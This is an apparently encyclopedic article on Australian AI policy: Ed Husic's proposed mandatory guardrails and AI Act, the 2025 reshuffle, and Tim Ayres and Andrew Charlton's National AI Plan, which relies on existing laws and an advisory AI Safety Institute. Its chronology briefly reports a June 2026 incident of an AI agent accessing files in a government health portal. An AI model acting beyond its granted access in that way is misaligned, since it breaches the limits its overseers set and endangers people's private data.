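# Ed Husic and Tim Ayres on AI safety and regulation in Australia

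## The ministers, their offices and the choice they faced

Ed Husic and Tim Ayres are Australian Labor politicians who have each run the federal ministry responsible for artificial intelligence (AI). Husic, minister from June 2022 to May 2025, proposed "mandatory guardrails", ten legally binding duties for companies that develop or use high-risk AI. This covered AI that could seriously harm people's rights, health, safety or legal position, along with the most general-purpose models. Ayres succeeded him and, with assistant minister Andrew Charlton, dropped the proposal in December 2025. The government would instead rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute, which would test models and advise regulators. Husic, now a backbencher, has since argued for a dedicated AI Act covering the whole economy.

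In 2026 the government moved back towards binding rules. In July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised laws on AI data centres' use of power and water, and on creative copyright, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australian PM says to enact laws to govern AI* (2026). In November the government announced "mandatory" safeguards for the companies that build the most capable models, and a regulator to oversee them, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Whether these measures amount to what Husic had asked for is still disputed.

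### Three men and a factional deal

Before entering parliament, Husic was national president of the communications, electrical and plumbing union. He has represented the western Sydney seat of Chifley since 2010. He became Minister for Industry and Science on 1 June 2022 and left the post on 12 May 2025, days after Labor comfortably won an election.

Husic lost his place in the ministry because of how Labor divides posts between its factions. The Left and Right share the 30 places in proportion to their numbers, state by state. SBS News' *Labor MP Ed Husic calls deputy PM 'factional assassin'* reports that the New South Wales Right, Husic's group, held more places than its share and the Victorian Right fewer. Capital Brief adds two causes: the Left had gained members, and the Victorian Right wanted another place after Bill Shorten, a former party leader, retired. Deputy Prime Minister Richard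 Marles, who leads the Victorian Right, pressed its claim. Husic says in The Nightly's *Husic takes aim at ‘factional assassin’ Deputy Prime Minister* that he volunteered to step down once Marles refused to give way, to spare his colleagues a ballot.

Some of Husic's supporters see the loss of his post as punishment for his dissent on Gaza and on the direction of AI policy, according to The Point's *Labor can't wait for an electoral collapse to find its courage* (2026). This evidence is thin and dates from eighteen months after the event. In his first interview after losing the post, as SBS News reported it, Husic spoke of factions and called his stance on Gaza "a factor", but did not mention AI. The Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, also lost his place in the same deal.

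Ayres became Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science on 13 May 2025. He had been a senator for New South Wales since 2019 and an assistant minister for trade and manufacturing in the previous term, and was a former state secretary of the manufacturing workers' union. He belongs to the Left faction, which nominated him, so he took over Husic's portfolio but not his factional place.

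Charlton, an economist and the MP for Parramatta since 2022, became Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy on the same day, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *About Assistant Minister Charlton*. He is also Cabinet Secretary, a role with procedural duties: he helps to schedule business, advises ministers on their papers and authorises the minutes. Because of this role, he attends every cabinet meeting, which is unusual for an assistant minister.

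### Who holds which part of AI policy

Australia has no ministry of AI. The Administrative Arrangements Order formally allocates subjects and Acts among ministers, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Administrative Arrangements Order* (2025) page. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Administrative Arrangements Order* (2025), which took effect on Ayres's first day, makes the industry department responsible for technology policy, including the "safe and responsible use" of technology, and for coordinating digital policy across the economy. AI falls under those headings. The order also changed the wording of the technology remit and made "sovereign capability" a priority for the department, according to InnovationAus' *Industry department given new ‘sovereign capability’ orders*. The same minister is therefore responsible for both spreading AI through Australian business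 and restraining it.

The industry minister administers Acts on patents, trade marks, measurement, space launches and offshore petroleum, among other things, but none is a general law on the harms AI might do. Other ministers are responsible for the laws that cover those harms. The Attorney-General has privacy, copyright, most criminal law and the Acts against discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. The communications minister has the Online Safety Act, and Home Affairs has cyber security and critical infrastructure.

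The people in these posts also changed in May 2025. Startup Daily reported that Michelle Rowland became Attorney-General. iTnews' *Gov names new tech, communications ministers* reported that Anika Wells took communications and Tony Burke kept cyber security along with Home Affairs.

Husic's answers at the launch of the guardrails proposal in September 2024 show this division. In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, a journalist asked whether users would be able to stop Meta's AI from scanning their posts. Husic referred the question to the communications minister, who was working on online harms with the platforms and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator. He credited the Attorney-General with work on deepfakes and copyright, and the education minister with work on schools. He said that probably about a dozen laws were involved. When asked who coordinated the work,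 he said it went on between ministers and departments.

### What an industry minister can decide, and what he can say

Cabinet, the group of senior ministers chaired by the Prime Minister, makes the government's major decisions. It exists by convention and is not mentioned in the Constitution or any statute. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Cabinet Handbook* (2026) sets out its working rules. Albanese and Charlton introduced this sixteenth edition as continuing the core conventions.

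There are no strict rules about what must go to cabinet, and the Prime Minister sets the agenda. But a proposal normally goes there if it involves new or amended legislation or regulations, affects the budget, involves several portfolios or may cause public controversy. Any binding rule on AI would meet at least two of these criteria.

An industry minister acting alone therefore has fairly modest tools. He can promote good practice and publish voluntary guidance, provided it stays uncontroversial. He can also use powers that an Act gives to him personally. Cabinet would normally discuss a controversial use of those powers and may offer a view, but it cannot make the decision for him. He must ask the Prime Minister before starting a major policy review, and he needs the agreement of both the Prime Minister and the finance minister even to bring forward a proposal for a new public body. If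 every interested minister consents and the matter is not sensitive, he can save time by asking the Prime Minister to settle it by letter.

Under the convention of collective responsibility, a cabinet decision binds every minister, including those outside cabinet and those who were absent or disagreed. Ministers may argue freely in the meeting, but they must support the result in public. A cabinet minister who wants to publicly reject it must first resign from cabinet.

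Cabinet solidarity explains the timing of Husic's dissent. As a minister, he could argue privately for a dedicated AI Act, but in public he had to present it as one of several options, as he did in September 2024. The convention stopped applying to him when he moved to the backbench in May 2025. Labor backbenchers must still vote the way their parliamentary party decides, but they can say publicly that a policy is wrong.

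The convention also limits how much Ayres's and Charlton's statements reveal about their own views. It requires them to defend the government's decision of December 2025. Cabinet discussions are confidential, so what either man argued for in private is unknown.

### Four ways to regulate

Husic's 2024 package contained a voluntary standard, which took effect immediately, and three options for binding law. Dogan Kosterit (2026), in *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan*, summarises the options as amending existing legislation area by area, passing framework legislation, or passing a new AI-specific Act.

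Hiring is a good test of the differences. Husic used it as his "simple example" of high-risk AI, because AI has been shown to discriminate by race, gender or age. Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks 5,000 job applications, and its managers interview only the top 200 applicants.

**A voluntary standard** sets out good practice but attaches no penalty. The chain could check the rankings for bias, tell applicants that software read their forms, let a manager overrule it, and let rejected applicants seek a review. It would not breach the standard if it did none of these things. The advantage is speed, since a standard needs no bill. Figures that Husic quoted at the launch showed the drawback. In the Responsible AI Index, a survey by the government's National AI Centre, around 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI, but less than a third were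 following best practice.

**Amending existing laws one by one** would build on the legal duties the chain already has. The discrimination Acts forbid it to turn people away because of their sex, race, age or disability, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. But these laws mostly work after the event. A rejected applicant has to suspect the ranking and complain about it, and she may never learn that there was one. Parliament can fix a gap like that in whichever Act it appears, and has done so here with new privacy rules that begin on 10 December 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). They require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people. An applicant who reads the policy could then find out that software may have ranked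 her. Those rules would still not require the chain to test the software for bias before using it. That would take another amendment, quite possibly to a different Act under a different minister.

**Framework legislation** changes many laws at once. One statute would define high-risk AI and list the duties that go with it, and amendments to existing Acts would add those duties to laws that regulators already enforce. The chain would follow a single list of duties, including testing before use, and would answer to the privacy, discrimination and workplace regulators it deals with now. This approach is attractive because those regulators know their fields, but a use of AI that no existing Act covered could still escape the duties.

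**A dedicated AI Act** would require the supermarket chain to assess and test the software before ranking applicants, and could also place duties on the developer that sold it. A regulator could act on a failure to test even if no applicant proved discrimination. One law would cover the supermarket, the bank and the hospital, including uses that older Acts had missed. The drawback is overlap, since a single biased ranking might breach both the AI Act and the Sex Discrimination Act. Parliament would also have to write a definition of high-risk AI that still made sense several years later. Even this option was only an outline in 2024. When a journalist asked about fines, Husic said the consultation would deal with compliance and enforcement.

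The routes also divide the work among ministers differently. If the government amends laws one by one, the Attorney-General and other ministers do most of the work, and the industry minister can do little more than urge them on. If it chooses a dedicated Act, he might carry the main bill himself, but he would first have to persuade those colleagues to accept new duties that cut across their own laws.

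The government had still not made the choice when Husic left office. A month later, in The Guardian's *Australia has ‘no alternative’ but to embrace AI* (2025), Ayres said that the response would include legislation and regulation, but that the government had yet to decide their form. He was already emphasising opportunity, saying that Australia had to "lean in hard" or end up on the end of somebody else's supply chain.

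### Chronology

- **June 2023:** Husic opens a public consultation on safe and responsible AI.
- **November 2023:** Husic attends the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.
- **September 2024:** Husic releases the mandatory guardrails proposal and the voluntary standard.
- **3 May 2025:** Labor wins a second term at the federal election.
- **13 May 2025:** Ayres and Charlton take office.
- **November 2025:** The government announces the AI Safety Institute.
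- **2 December 2025:** The government publishes the National AI Plan, which adopts the existing-laws approach.
- **18 June 2026:** An AI agent accesses files in a government health portal, on the date given in EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026).
- **15 July 2026:** Albanese announces the Australian Standards for AI and an Office of AI in his department.
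- **10 November 2026:** Albanese announces mandatory duties for frontier AI companies and a new AI safety regulator.

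## Husic's case for mandatory guardrails and an AI Act

When Husic opened the first consultation in June 2023, he treated the need for binding rules as an open question. In *Safe and responsible AI*, the release announcing the consultation, he said that Australia already had some safeguards and should consider whether they were fit for purpose. The accompanying discussion paper covered existing rules in Australia and overseas, possible gaps and several options for filling them. Husic called the task a "balancing act" and included new antibiotics and fraud prevention among AI's benefits.

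Within five months Husic had ruled out leaving the matter to the companies. In November 2023 he signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk, and gave a radio interview from the summit. The presenter, Sabra Lane, pointed out that the American president had just signed an executive order on AI and that Europe had acted too, and asked why Australia was taking so long. In *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, Husic replied that CSIRO, the national science agency, had already set up a network on responsible AI. He said the consultation had produced broad agreement that voluntary commitments would not be enough, though people still disagreed about the best form of regulation. He wanted much more testing and auditing, so that companies did not "mark their own homework". When Lane asked whether laws would come within six months, he said he hoped to finish "in the very near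 future".

The government committed to mandatory guardrails in January 2024, in its interim response to more than 500 submissions. Husic announced a voluntary safety standard, voluntary labelling of AI-generated material, and an expert group to help design binding rules for high-risk uses. "The days of self-regulation are gone," Husic said in *Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*.

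Some reporters thought this was slow. One said the EU, South Korea and Canada were further ahead and asked whether Australia should already have draft legislation. Husic answered that the EU would rely on voluntary arrangements that year, before its Act took effect, and that Canada was still working on its bill. When another reporter suggested that Australia was waiting to see what other countries did, he disagreed and said work on both sets of rules would start immediately. His point about other countries was fair, but he also said the expert group would have to sketch the guardrails before anyone drafted a law, and he would not set a deadline beyond wanting the work to happen that year.

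### What counted as high-risk AI

Husic released the detailed proposal in September 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) divides high-risk AI into two categories.

The first depends on how an organisation uses the system. The organisation would have to consider possible harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
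- a person's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law.

A sixth principle, the severity and extent of those harms, largely determines which systems are high-risk. Software that decides from a CV whether someone is suitable for a job would be high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records would probably not be. A rostering system falls between them, and could be high-risk if it took no account of a worker's caring duties. The risk of facial recognition also depends on its purpose, since unlocking a phone is different from deciding who may receive a government service.

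The EU and Canada had instead drawn up lists of high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement. The department preferred principles because a list can include harmless uses and may not keep up with new uses. Under principles, though, each organisation has to judge its own case, and a company with a borderline product has an incentive to judge it safe. The department asked for views on whether to switch to a list and whether to ban some uses altogether.

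The second category was general-purpose models, which people can use or adapt for many tasks. GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was one. Nobody can foresee everything people will do with such a model, so a test based on its intended use does not work well.

The department was not entirely consistent about which models it meant. It introduced this category as covering only "advanced, highly-capable" models, but then proposed guardrails for all general-purpose models, which it defined broadly enough to include quite small ones. The EU applies some rules to every general-purpose model and additional rules to those that pose "systemic risk". The department asked whether Australia should set a narrower scope, perhaps covering only models whose training took more than 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies building general-purpose models therefore could not yet tell which of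 them the rules would cover.

### The ten guardrails

An organisation that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have to:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, covering who is responsible for what, how it trains staff and how it plans to comply.
2. Manage risks throughout the life of the system, starting before anyone uses it. If it could not remove a risk, it would have to contain it, and a severe enough risk might mean not deploying the system at all.
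3. Protect the system from attack and look after its data. It would have to obtain training data legally, disclose the sources and check for bias.
4. Test the model before release against measurable standards, then keep monitoring it. A developer of facial recognition would test its accuracy for different social groups. Developers of general-purpose models would also have to run adversarial tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous capabilities.
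5. Keep a person in meaningful control. That person would need to understand the system well enough to interpret its output. Where live supervision is impractical, someone must be able to review a decision later and reverse it.
6. Tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI system, and use best efforts to make AI-generated content detectable.
7. Give people whom the system harms a way to complain or challenge the result, with enough information to make the challenge worthwhile.
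8. Share information along the supply chain. Developers would explain a model's data, limits and risks to the businesses using it, and those businesses would report serious failures back.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance, including test results and descriptions of the data. Anyone training a state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to disclose the training run to the government.
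10. Complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the other guardrails, before release. It would have to repeat the assessment periodically and after any major change.

The department wanted each duty to fall on whoever was best able to control the risk. For the supermarket chain's hiring software, the developer is the company that sold it, which would do most of the testing for bias because it has the training data. The chain is the deployer, so it would tell applicants about the software, monitor its rankings and handle complaints, while applicants would have no duties.

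This division is harder to apply if the chain retrains the software on its own hiring records. The EU treats a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its developer. The department asked how much a deployer should be able to change a system before being treated as the developer in Australia. It also asked how to treat open-source models, which anyone can download and alter without the original developer's involvement.

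The department suggested that developers, independent assessors or regulators might carry out the conformity assessments under the tenth guardrail, depending partly on how many qualified assessors were available. This was a weakness because developers might still judge their own compliance, although they would at least have to keep records that a regulator could inspect.

Husic released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on the same day. In January he had described it as a tool for lower-risk AI, with mandatory rules to follow for higher-risk AI. In September, in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Husic (2024) instead presented it as practical guidance to help businesses with high-risk uses of AI prepare for the mandatory rules while the government worked on the law.

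### Three options and no stated preference

When Husic released the paper, he said the government would choose how to legislate the guardrails after a four-week consultation, which closed on 4 October 2024. The options were to amend existing laws, pass framework legislation or pass a dedicated AI Act.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources did not recommend one either, but its analysis tended to favour an Act. If the government amended existing laws one by one, regulators could require checks before release only where those laws already allowed it, as the law on medicines and medical devices does. The department expected this approach to worsen gaps and inconsistencies. The duties in framework legislation might not apply to developers, because many existing laws cover only businesses that use AI.

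An AI Act would cover developers directly and come with an independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. To deal with overlap, the department took a rule from a Canadian bill that let an existing law prevail wherever it already met or exceeded the new standard. AI in medical devices, for example, could stay with the medicines regulator. Canada never tested this design, because its bill lapsed in January 2025.

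As minister, Husic publicly offered a standalone AI Act only as the third of three options, though he may well have already wanted one. Later press reports make his position sound firmer than it was. The Guardian's *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI*, from August 2025, says he set out plans for a standalone AI Act as minister, and its *AI companies want to water down Australia's copyright laws* refers to his "vision for a dedicated AI act".

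### Why he wanted binding rules

Husic's simplest argument was that Australians had asked for protection. At the September launch he cited research by the University of Queensland and KPMG that found less than half of the public believed the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. He also pointed to the consultations, where people had said they wanted protection if things went "off the rails". This is good evidence of unease but weaker evidence for any particular law, since people who write submissions are not a representative sample and the survey figure he quoted measured attitudes to AI in general.

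Husic's second argument was that regulation would help business. He told reporters in January 2024 that low trust had become a "handbrake" on the use of AI, so rules that made people more confident would help companies to sell it. He also said that some of the biggest companies in generative AI had told governments at the Bletchley summit that they needed a regulatory framework. These companies answer to shareholders, and none wants to pay for precautions that its rivals skip, a disadvantage that a common rule would remove. He compared AI with medicines and airlines, two industries that keep innovating under strict safety regulation.

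The claim about trust is difficult to test. By June 2025, more than 40 per cent of small and medium businesses were adopting AI, according to a government tracker reported in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. They were doing so without mandatory guardrails. Distrust had clearly not stopped them, though they might have moved faster if there had been less of it.

The strongest part of Husic's case was that guardrails could prevent harm. Like the rejected job applicant, a person harmed by AI may never find out, so a remedy after the event is of little use to her. The department's paper describes an AI-driven pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Its readings were too high for patients with darker skin, so doctors undertreated them. These patients would have no reason to suspect the device, and would struggle to prove the fault if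 they did. The same error could affect patients in every hospital that bought the device. A developer that had to test it on people with different skin tones before selling it would have a good chance of finding the problem before it harmed anyone.

Australia already regulates medicines this way, and the department argued that people cannot always be expected to negotiate their own safety. This reasoning works less well for general-purpose models. If nobody can foresee every use of a model, testers cannot check them all before release. That is a reason to keep monitoring models after release, as the fourth guardrail would have required, and to expect that some harms will still occur.

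One of Husic's own examples was poor. In January 2024 he cited the British Post Office scandal as a case of people losing their jobs because of an AI model, but the software involved, Horizon, was a conventional accounting system. The scandal shows what can happen when an organisation trusts a computer over the people it accuses, but it is not evidence that AI needs its own law.

At the September launch, Husic also described AI that interacts with children as a high-risk area, although he was not considering age limits. The aims of his plan for an AI Act include minimising harm to children, protecting mental and physical wellbeing, and preserving civil liberties (ABC News, 2026).

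### Complaints about delay and investment

Husic left office in May 2025 without introducing a bill. The Coalition, the main opposition, accused him of endless consultation, and the timetable partly supports the charge. He had opened the first consultation almost two years earlier. When the second closed, seven months before the election, the government had still not decided how to define high-risk AI, how to treat general-purpose models, what the penalties would be or what type of law to use.

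Husic defended himself by saying the government had moved early on a difficult problem. At the September launch, he said he had begun consulting roughly six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When a journalist asked whether the guardrails would be in place the following year, he would not pre-empt the consultation, but he called the idea that government could avoid acting "fanciful" and said there had to be some kind of enforceable framework.

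The subject was complicated, and any bill would have needed the agreement of several other ministers. It is not publicly known whether the delay came from colleagues' resistance, the election or unfinished policy work. Because of the delay, Husic's successors could drop the guardrails without repealing anything. ABC News reported in 2026 that the government had also scrapped plans for a permanent AI advisory body, which Husic had promised in 2024.

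Another complaint was that Husic had put regulation ahead of building an Australian AI industry. At the same launch, a journalist said that comparable countries had concentrated on investment and written their rules in the background, and that two prominent AI researchers, Toby Walsh and Anton van den Hengel, thought Australia was massively underinvesting. Husic disagreed, saying that about 500 Australian firms were developing AI and that he had championed a $1 billion target for critical technologies within the National Reconstruction Fund, a government investment fund. Companies were free to build an Australian large language model, he said, but it would cost billions and need a solid business case.

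This was only a partial answer, because the $1 billion was a target for a group of technologies, not a budget for AI. Husic later moved closer to his critics. Mizen (2026) reported in February that Husic wanted the government to put taxpayers' money into local AI development. Husic also wanted it to approve foreign AI giants' investments only if they gave Australian businesses privileged access to their technology.

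### From the backbench

Husic seems to have made his first clear public call for an AI Act in June 2025, within weeks of losing the ministry. "We should at least have our own AI Act," he said at the Australian Financial Review's AI Summit, where Ayres also spoke, Information Age reported. He doubted that it would happen in that term of government. He described the existing rules as a "Swiss cheese landscape" and proposed an umbrella Act that would encourage companies to think ahead about risks and be open about them. He worried that without something "solid and uniform", the government would be improvising.

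Husic had given these reasons as minister, and he now used them to support one of the three options. His "Swiss cheese" remark summarises the department's objection to amending laws one at a time. Whether an Act is the best remedy depends on how many gaps there are and how hard they are to fix separately, and Husic did not say how many there are.

By August the argument had spread through Labor's parliamentary caucus. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Split in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Abandon AI Laws* (2025) named Husic as a leading advocate of comprehensive regulation, while some colleagues wanted a lighter approach to encourage innovation. The Coalition's Andrew Bragg took advantage of the disagreement, saying in *Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI* that Labor had "more positions than you can poke a stick at". In December the government decided against Husic's approach.

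In 2026, the government published its Data Centre Expectations, a non-binding statement of what it wanted from data centre developers on energy, water and community benefit. Husic objected that the expectations lacked enforcement power. He had made a similar point about AI companies at Bletchley.

In July, before Albanese's speech on AI, Husic urged his colleagues to put stricter rules on big technology companies. He also opposed any weakening of copyright law for their benefit, which he said would be "going against the ethos" of the Labor Party. The Guardian's *Ed Husic tells Labor to get tougher on AI companies* shows that he was describing self-regulation by AI companies when he used the phrase "doomed to failure". The headline of SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) puts that phrase beside the Prime Minister's plan, as if Husic had condemned the plan itself.

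## Ayres and Charlton's case for existing laws and a safety institute

Ayres avoided a commitment on the guardrails in his first months as minister. In *Interview with Sally Sara, Radio National Breakfast*, from June 2025, Sara asked whether he could guarantee an AI Act in that term of government, and Ayres replied that the framework would "take time to get it right". He accepted that some laws might have to change but also wanted existing regulators to become more capable, for example in dealing with financial scams, an approach that became government policy six months later.

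Ayres was much more definite about the economy. Information Age's *Ayres urges Australia to lean in to AI* reports that his first major speech put AI at the heart of Future Made in Australia, the government's industry program. In Smith's *Minister Tim Ayres says job fears shouldn’t hold Australia back*, he placed himself between AI's "boosters" and its "doomsayers", and said he wanted to study the options on regulation "before I shoot my mouth off". But he said his instinctive response was "leaning into the opportunity". As a union official he had seen automation remove some factory jobs and create others, and he thought Australia would lose more work by falling behind other economies than by adopting AI.

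Smith reports that the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, planned to work with Ayres and Charlton to "capitalise on the huge gains on offer, not just set guardrails".

### AI law as a last resort

Chalmers had already asked the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, to look for ways to raise productivity. The commission's interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, advised the government in August 2025 to pause its work on mandatory guardrails, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. Commissioner Stephen King said economy-wide rules aimed at AI could make Australia "fall behind the curve".

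In its final report, the Productivity Commission said the government should first assess how much each use of AI adds to existing risks. It should then check whether existing law covers the added risk, perhaps with better guidance and enforcement, and amend the law if it does not. The government should consider an AI-specific rule only if these steps fail and a technology-neutral law, which applies whatever tool someone uses, would not work either.

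For the supermarket chain's hiring software, the government would first compare the software with the managers who used to read the applications, since they could be biased too. If the added risk came from one untested program rejecting thousands of people, the government would look for a way to require testing through the discrimination Acts before writing a new law.

The Commission estimated that AI would probably add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade. The figure does not measure how much the guardrails would have reduced that gain. The Commission also wanted ministers to finish, publish and act on their reviews of legal gaps as soon as possible, and to start any missing reviews immediately, so it was not advising the government to leave the law alone.

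The final report cited Husic's guardrails and the EU's AI Act as examples of regulation that should be a last resort. It came out on 10 December 2025, eight days after the government dropped the guardrails, so only the interim report could have influenced that decision.

Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, complained in *Productivity Commission promotes big tech’s regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025) that the Commission had "swallowed the AI marketing hype". The Gradient Institute (2025), an AI research organisation, accepted that the Commission's approach could work for traditional technologies and some kinds of AI. But it argued that advanced AI is general-purpose and its capabilities develop unpredictably, so examining one use at a time may miss uses nobody has thought of. Husic's department had put general-purpose models in a separate category for the same reason.

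### A divided caucus and an "Australian approach"

Labor was already arguing about AI when the Commission gave its advice. In August, *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation* (Sakkal, 2025) cited four government sources, two of them ministers, who said Labor was moving away from new laws. Ayres was working on a lighter model that mostly used existing rules. Senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah, who had researched the use of AI to diagnose disease, was "trenchantly opposed" to Husic's plan because she thought it would stifle a local industry. The Australian Council of Trade Unions wanted to go further than Husic in one respect, with a law to bar AI from businesses that could not reach agreement with their workers.

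Opponents of an AI Act also argued that it would do little good because no major AI company was based in Australia. This is a reasonable worry about developers, since Australia might struggle to enforce the law against companies overseas, but it is much weaker for businesses that use AI. The supermarket chain is in Australia regardless of who wrote its software, and several of the ten guardrails would have applied to it directly.

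Husic told Sakkal it was "exceptionally confident logic" to think that a technology likely to affect the whole economy did not need an economy-wide approach. He expected that a "Whac-A-Mole" method would need correcting later.

Charlton was due to lead a delegation to the United States that week to meet executives from OpenAI, the chip designer Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. The trip fits the government's growing interest in investment. Ayres was already working on the lighter model before Charlton left, so the trip is not evidence that the companies talked ministers out of the guardrails.

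A week later, Ayres told a technology conference that the government would develop "an Australian approach" over the coming months, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025). The phrase was vague, but he added that regulation had to be precise enough to "meet individual harms", which suggested separate changes to individual laws. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, told the same conference that abandoning Husic's work was "incredibly dangerous". Ayres declined to respond to him directly.

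### What the National AI Plan decided

The government published the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* page lists three goals:

- **Capture the opportunity** by building infrastructure, supporting Australian AI developers and attracting foreign investment.
- **Spread the benefits** through wider use of AI, training for workers and better public services.
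- **Keep Australians safe** through regulation, responsible business practices and work with other countries.

The Australian Government gave up mandatory guardrails under the third goal of its Plan. The Plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, makes established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. Each department and regulator remains responsible for finding, assessing and dealing with AI harms in its own field. Regulators report gaps in the law to the AI Safety Institute, which advises ministers, and ministers decide whether to change the law. The government expects businesses that build or use AI to identify harms and follow good practice, with voluntary guidance to help them. It says it "will not hesitate to intervene" if these measures prove inadequate.

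Under this system, if the discrimination regulator decided the law should require the supermarket chain to test its hiring software, it could tell the institute. The Attorney-General would then have to persuade cabinet and parliament to amend the relevant Act. Until the Act was amended, the chain could treat testing as optional.

The government had some evidence that existing laws can cope with AI. A Treasury review found that consumer law gives buyers of AI products the same strong protections as other buyers, and it recommended only minor clarifications. The medicines regulator already oversaw AI in medical software and had reviewed those rules. These findings are reassuring about products and medical devices but less useful to a job applicant, who is not buying a product.

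In *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*, on the evening of the Plan's release, Ferguson asked Ayres what had persuaded him that Australians would be safe without a European-style law. He replied, "I think this is the safest option for Australia." She pointed out that the government had not always thought so. Ayres said the government had worked through a process, that the technology was changing, and that he was watching how other governments responded.

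His best argument was that agencies' responsibilities should not overlap or leave "any ambiguity" about which one had to act. He promised that if regulators needed more powers, "they'll get them from this government."

Ambiguity is a danger, since two regulators with overlapping duties may each wait for the other to act. But in 2024 Husic's department had suggested avoiding this by letting an existing law prevail wherever it met the new standard. Ayres did not explain why that would fail, or why an Act would leave people less safe than the existing laws alone. His promise of new powers also depended on the government's willingness to legislate.

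### Objections to the Plan

Digital Rights Watch wanted separate AI legislation and regulators who could step in before serious harm. In its *Media Release* (2025), it called risk-management plans, testing and transparency "basic demands of any technology company". It listed harms that AI was already causing, including biased healthcare systems and chatbots that promoted suicide, and argued that waiting to see what happened was no longer good enough. Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor’s National AI Plan mixed* reports that Electronic Frontiers Australia, another digital rights group, wanted a law modelled on the EU's.

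In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*, the academics Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) questioned the claim that Australian law was already strong, given the government's backlog of reforms on privacy, consumer protection, automated government decisions, copyright and a digital duty of care (a duty on technology companies to make their services safer). They also said the decision was out of step with the more than 75 per cent of Australians who wanted AI regulation, and with South Korea, Japan, Brazil and China, which all had rules for AI-specific risks.

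Some other experts supported the government in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025). Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor, liked auditing existing law and building on the values behind it, such as fairness and privacy. Niloufer Selvadurai, also a law professor, thought this approach would help avoid gaps and overlaps. Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney welcomed it in principle but doubted it would happen, because he saw "very little political appetite to change laws". He pointed out that Treasury had consulted in 2024 on stronger competition rules for digital companies but had not even published the submissions.

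Nicholls accepts the government's theory but questions whether ministers will carry it out, which makes this objection the most damaging. The ministers gave their fullest answer in mid-2026, when *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, divided the work between portfolios. The communications minister would legislate the digital duty of care. The Attorney-General would consult on more privacy reform and develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. Others would work on AI in workplaces and examine consumer problems such as shops using surveillance to set prices. The list was sensible and made someone responsible for each problem, but more than six months after Ayres promised new powers, most of the work was still consultation or planning.

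The opposition criticised the Plan from the opposite direction. In *Tim Ayres’ Early Christmas Present for the Unions*, O’Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) said it had been written "by unions, for unions". DIGI, an industry group whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok, welcomed the Plan.

### An institute without powers

Australia committed to creating an AI safety institute at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, while Husic was minister. The government was also planning mandatory guardrails at the time, so the institute would have supplemented them. Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the Plan. It became the main new safety measure after the government dropped the guardrails.

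The institute's role sounded stronger at first. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton said the government would give it the capability to "ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". In the Plan, its job was to support existing regulators in doing this. When Ferguson pressed Ayres on whether the institute would have powers, he said that "right now it's going to advise".

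Officials were blunter in a February 2026 briefing for Charlton, included in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). They said the institute would have no statutory powers and was "not a compliance or enforcement body". It therefore could not compel regulators to act. The institute would be a branch of the department with four teams: one to watch for new risks and harms, one to test advanced models, one to advise agencies, and one to deal with regulators and track whether they acted on the risks it raised.

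Cyber Daily reported that Shoebridge called the institute a "toothless tiger". Ayres replied that enforcement was a job for other agencies. He said the eSafety Commissioner had already cracked down on deepfake pornography, and that the institute would help police, intelligence agencies and financial regulators in the same way. This approach works where a regulator has the power and the will to act, but it does not help much with harms that no regulator clearly covers.

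The institute's budget was also modest. Ayres and Charlton gave the figure as $29.9 million in *National AI Plan*. In an April reply to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) put it at $29.8 million over four years, then $7.9 million a year. Ayres had said at the November announcement, in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, that the institute would be "funded to do its job properly". In *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), Weatherall called the institute a critical step but questioned whether its budget was enough. She compared it with other countries' spending, in Australian dollars. Britain had allocated about $460 million to its institute in its 2025 spending review, Canada had allocated about $50 million over five years, and Singapore's institute had about $11 million a year.

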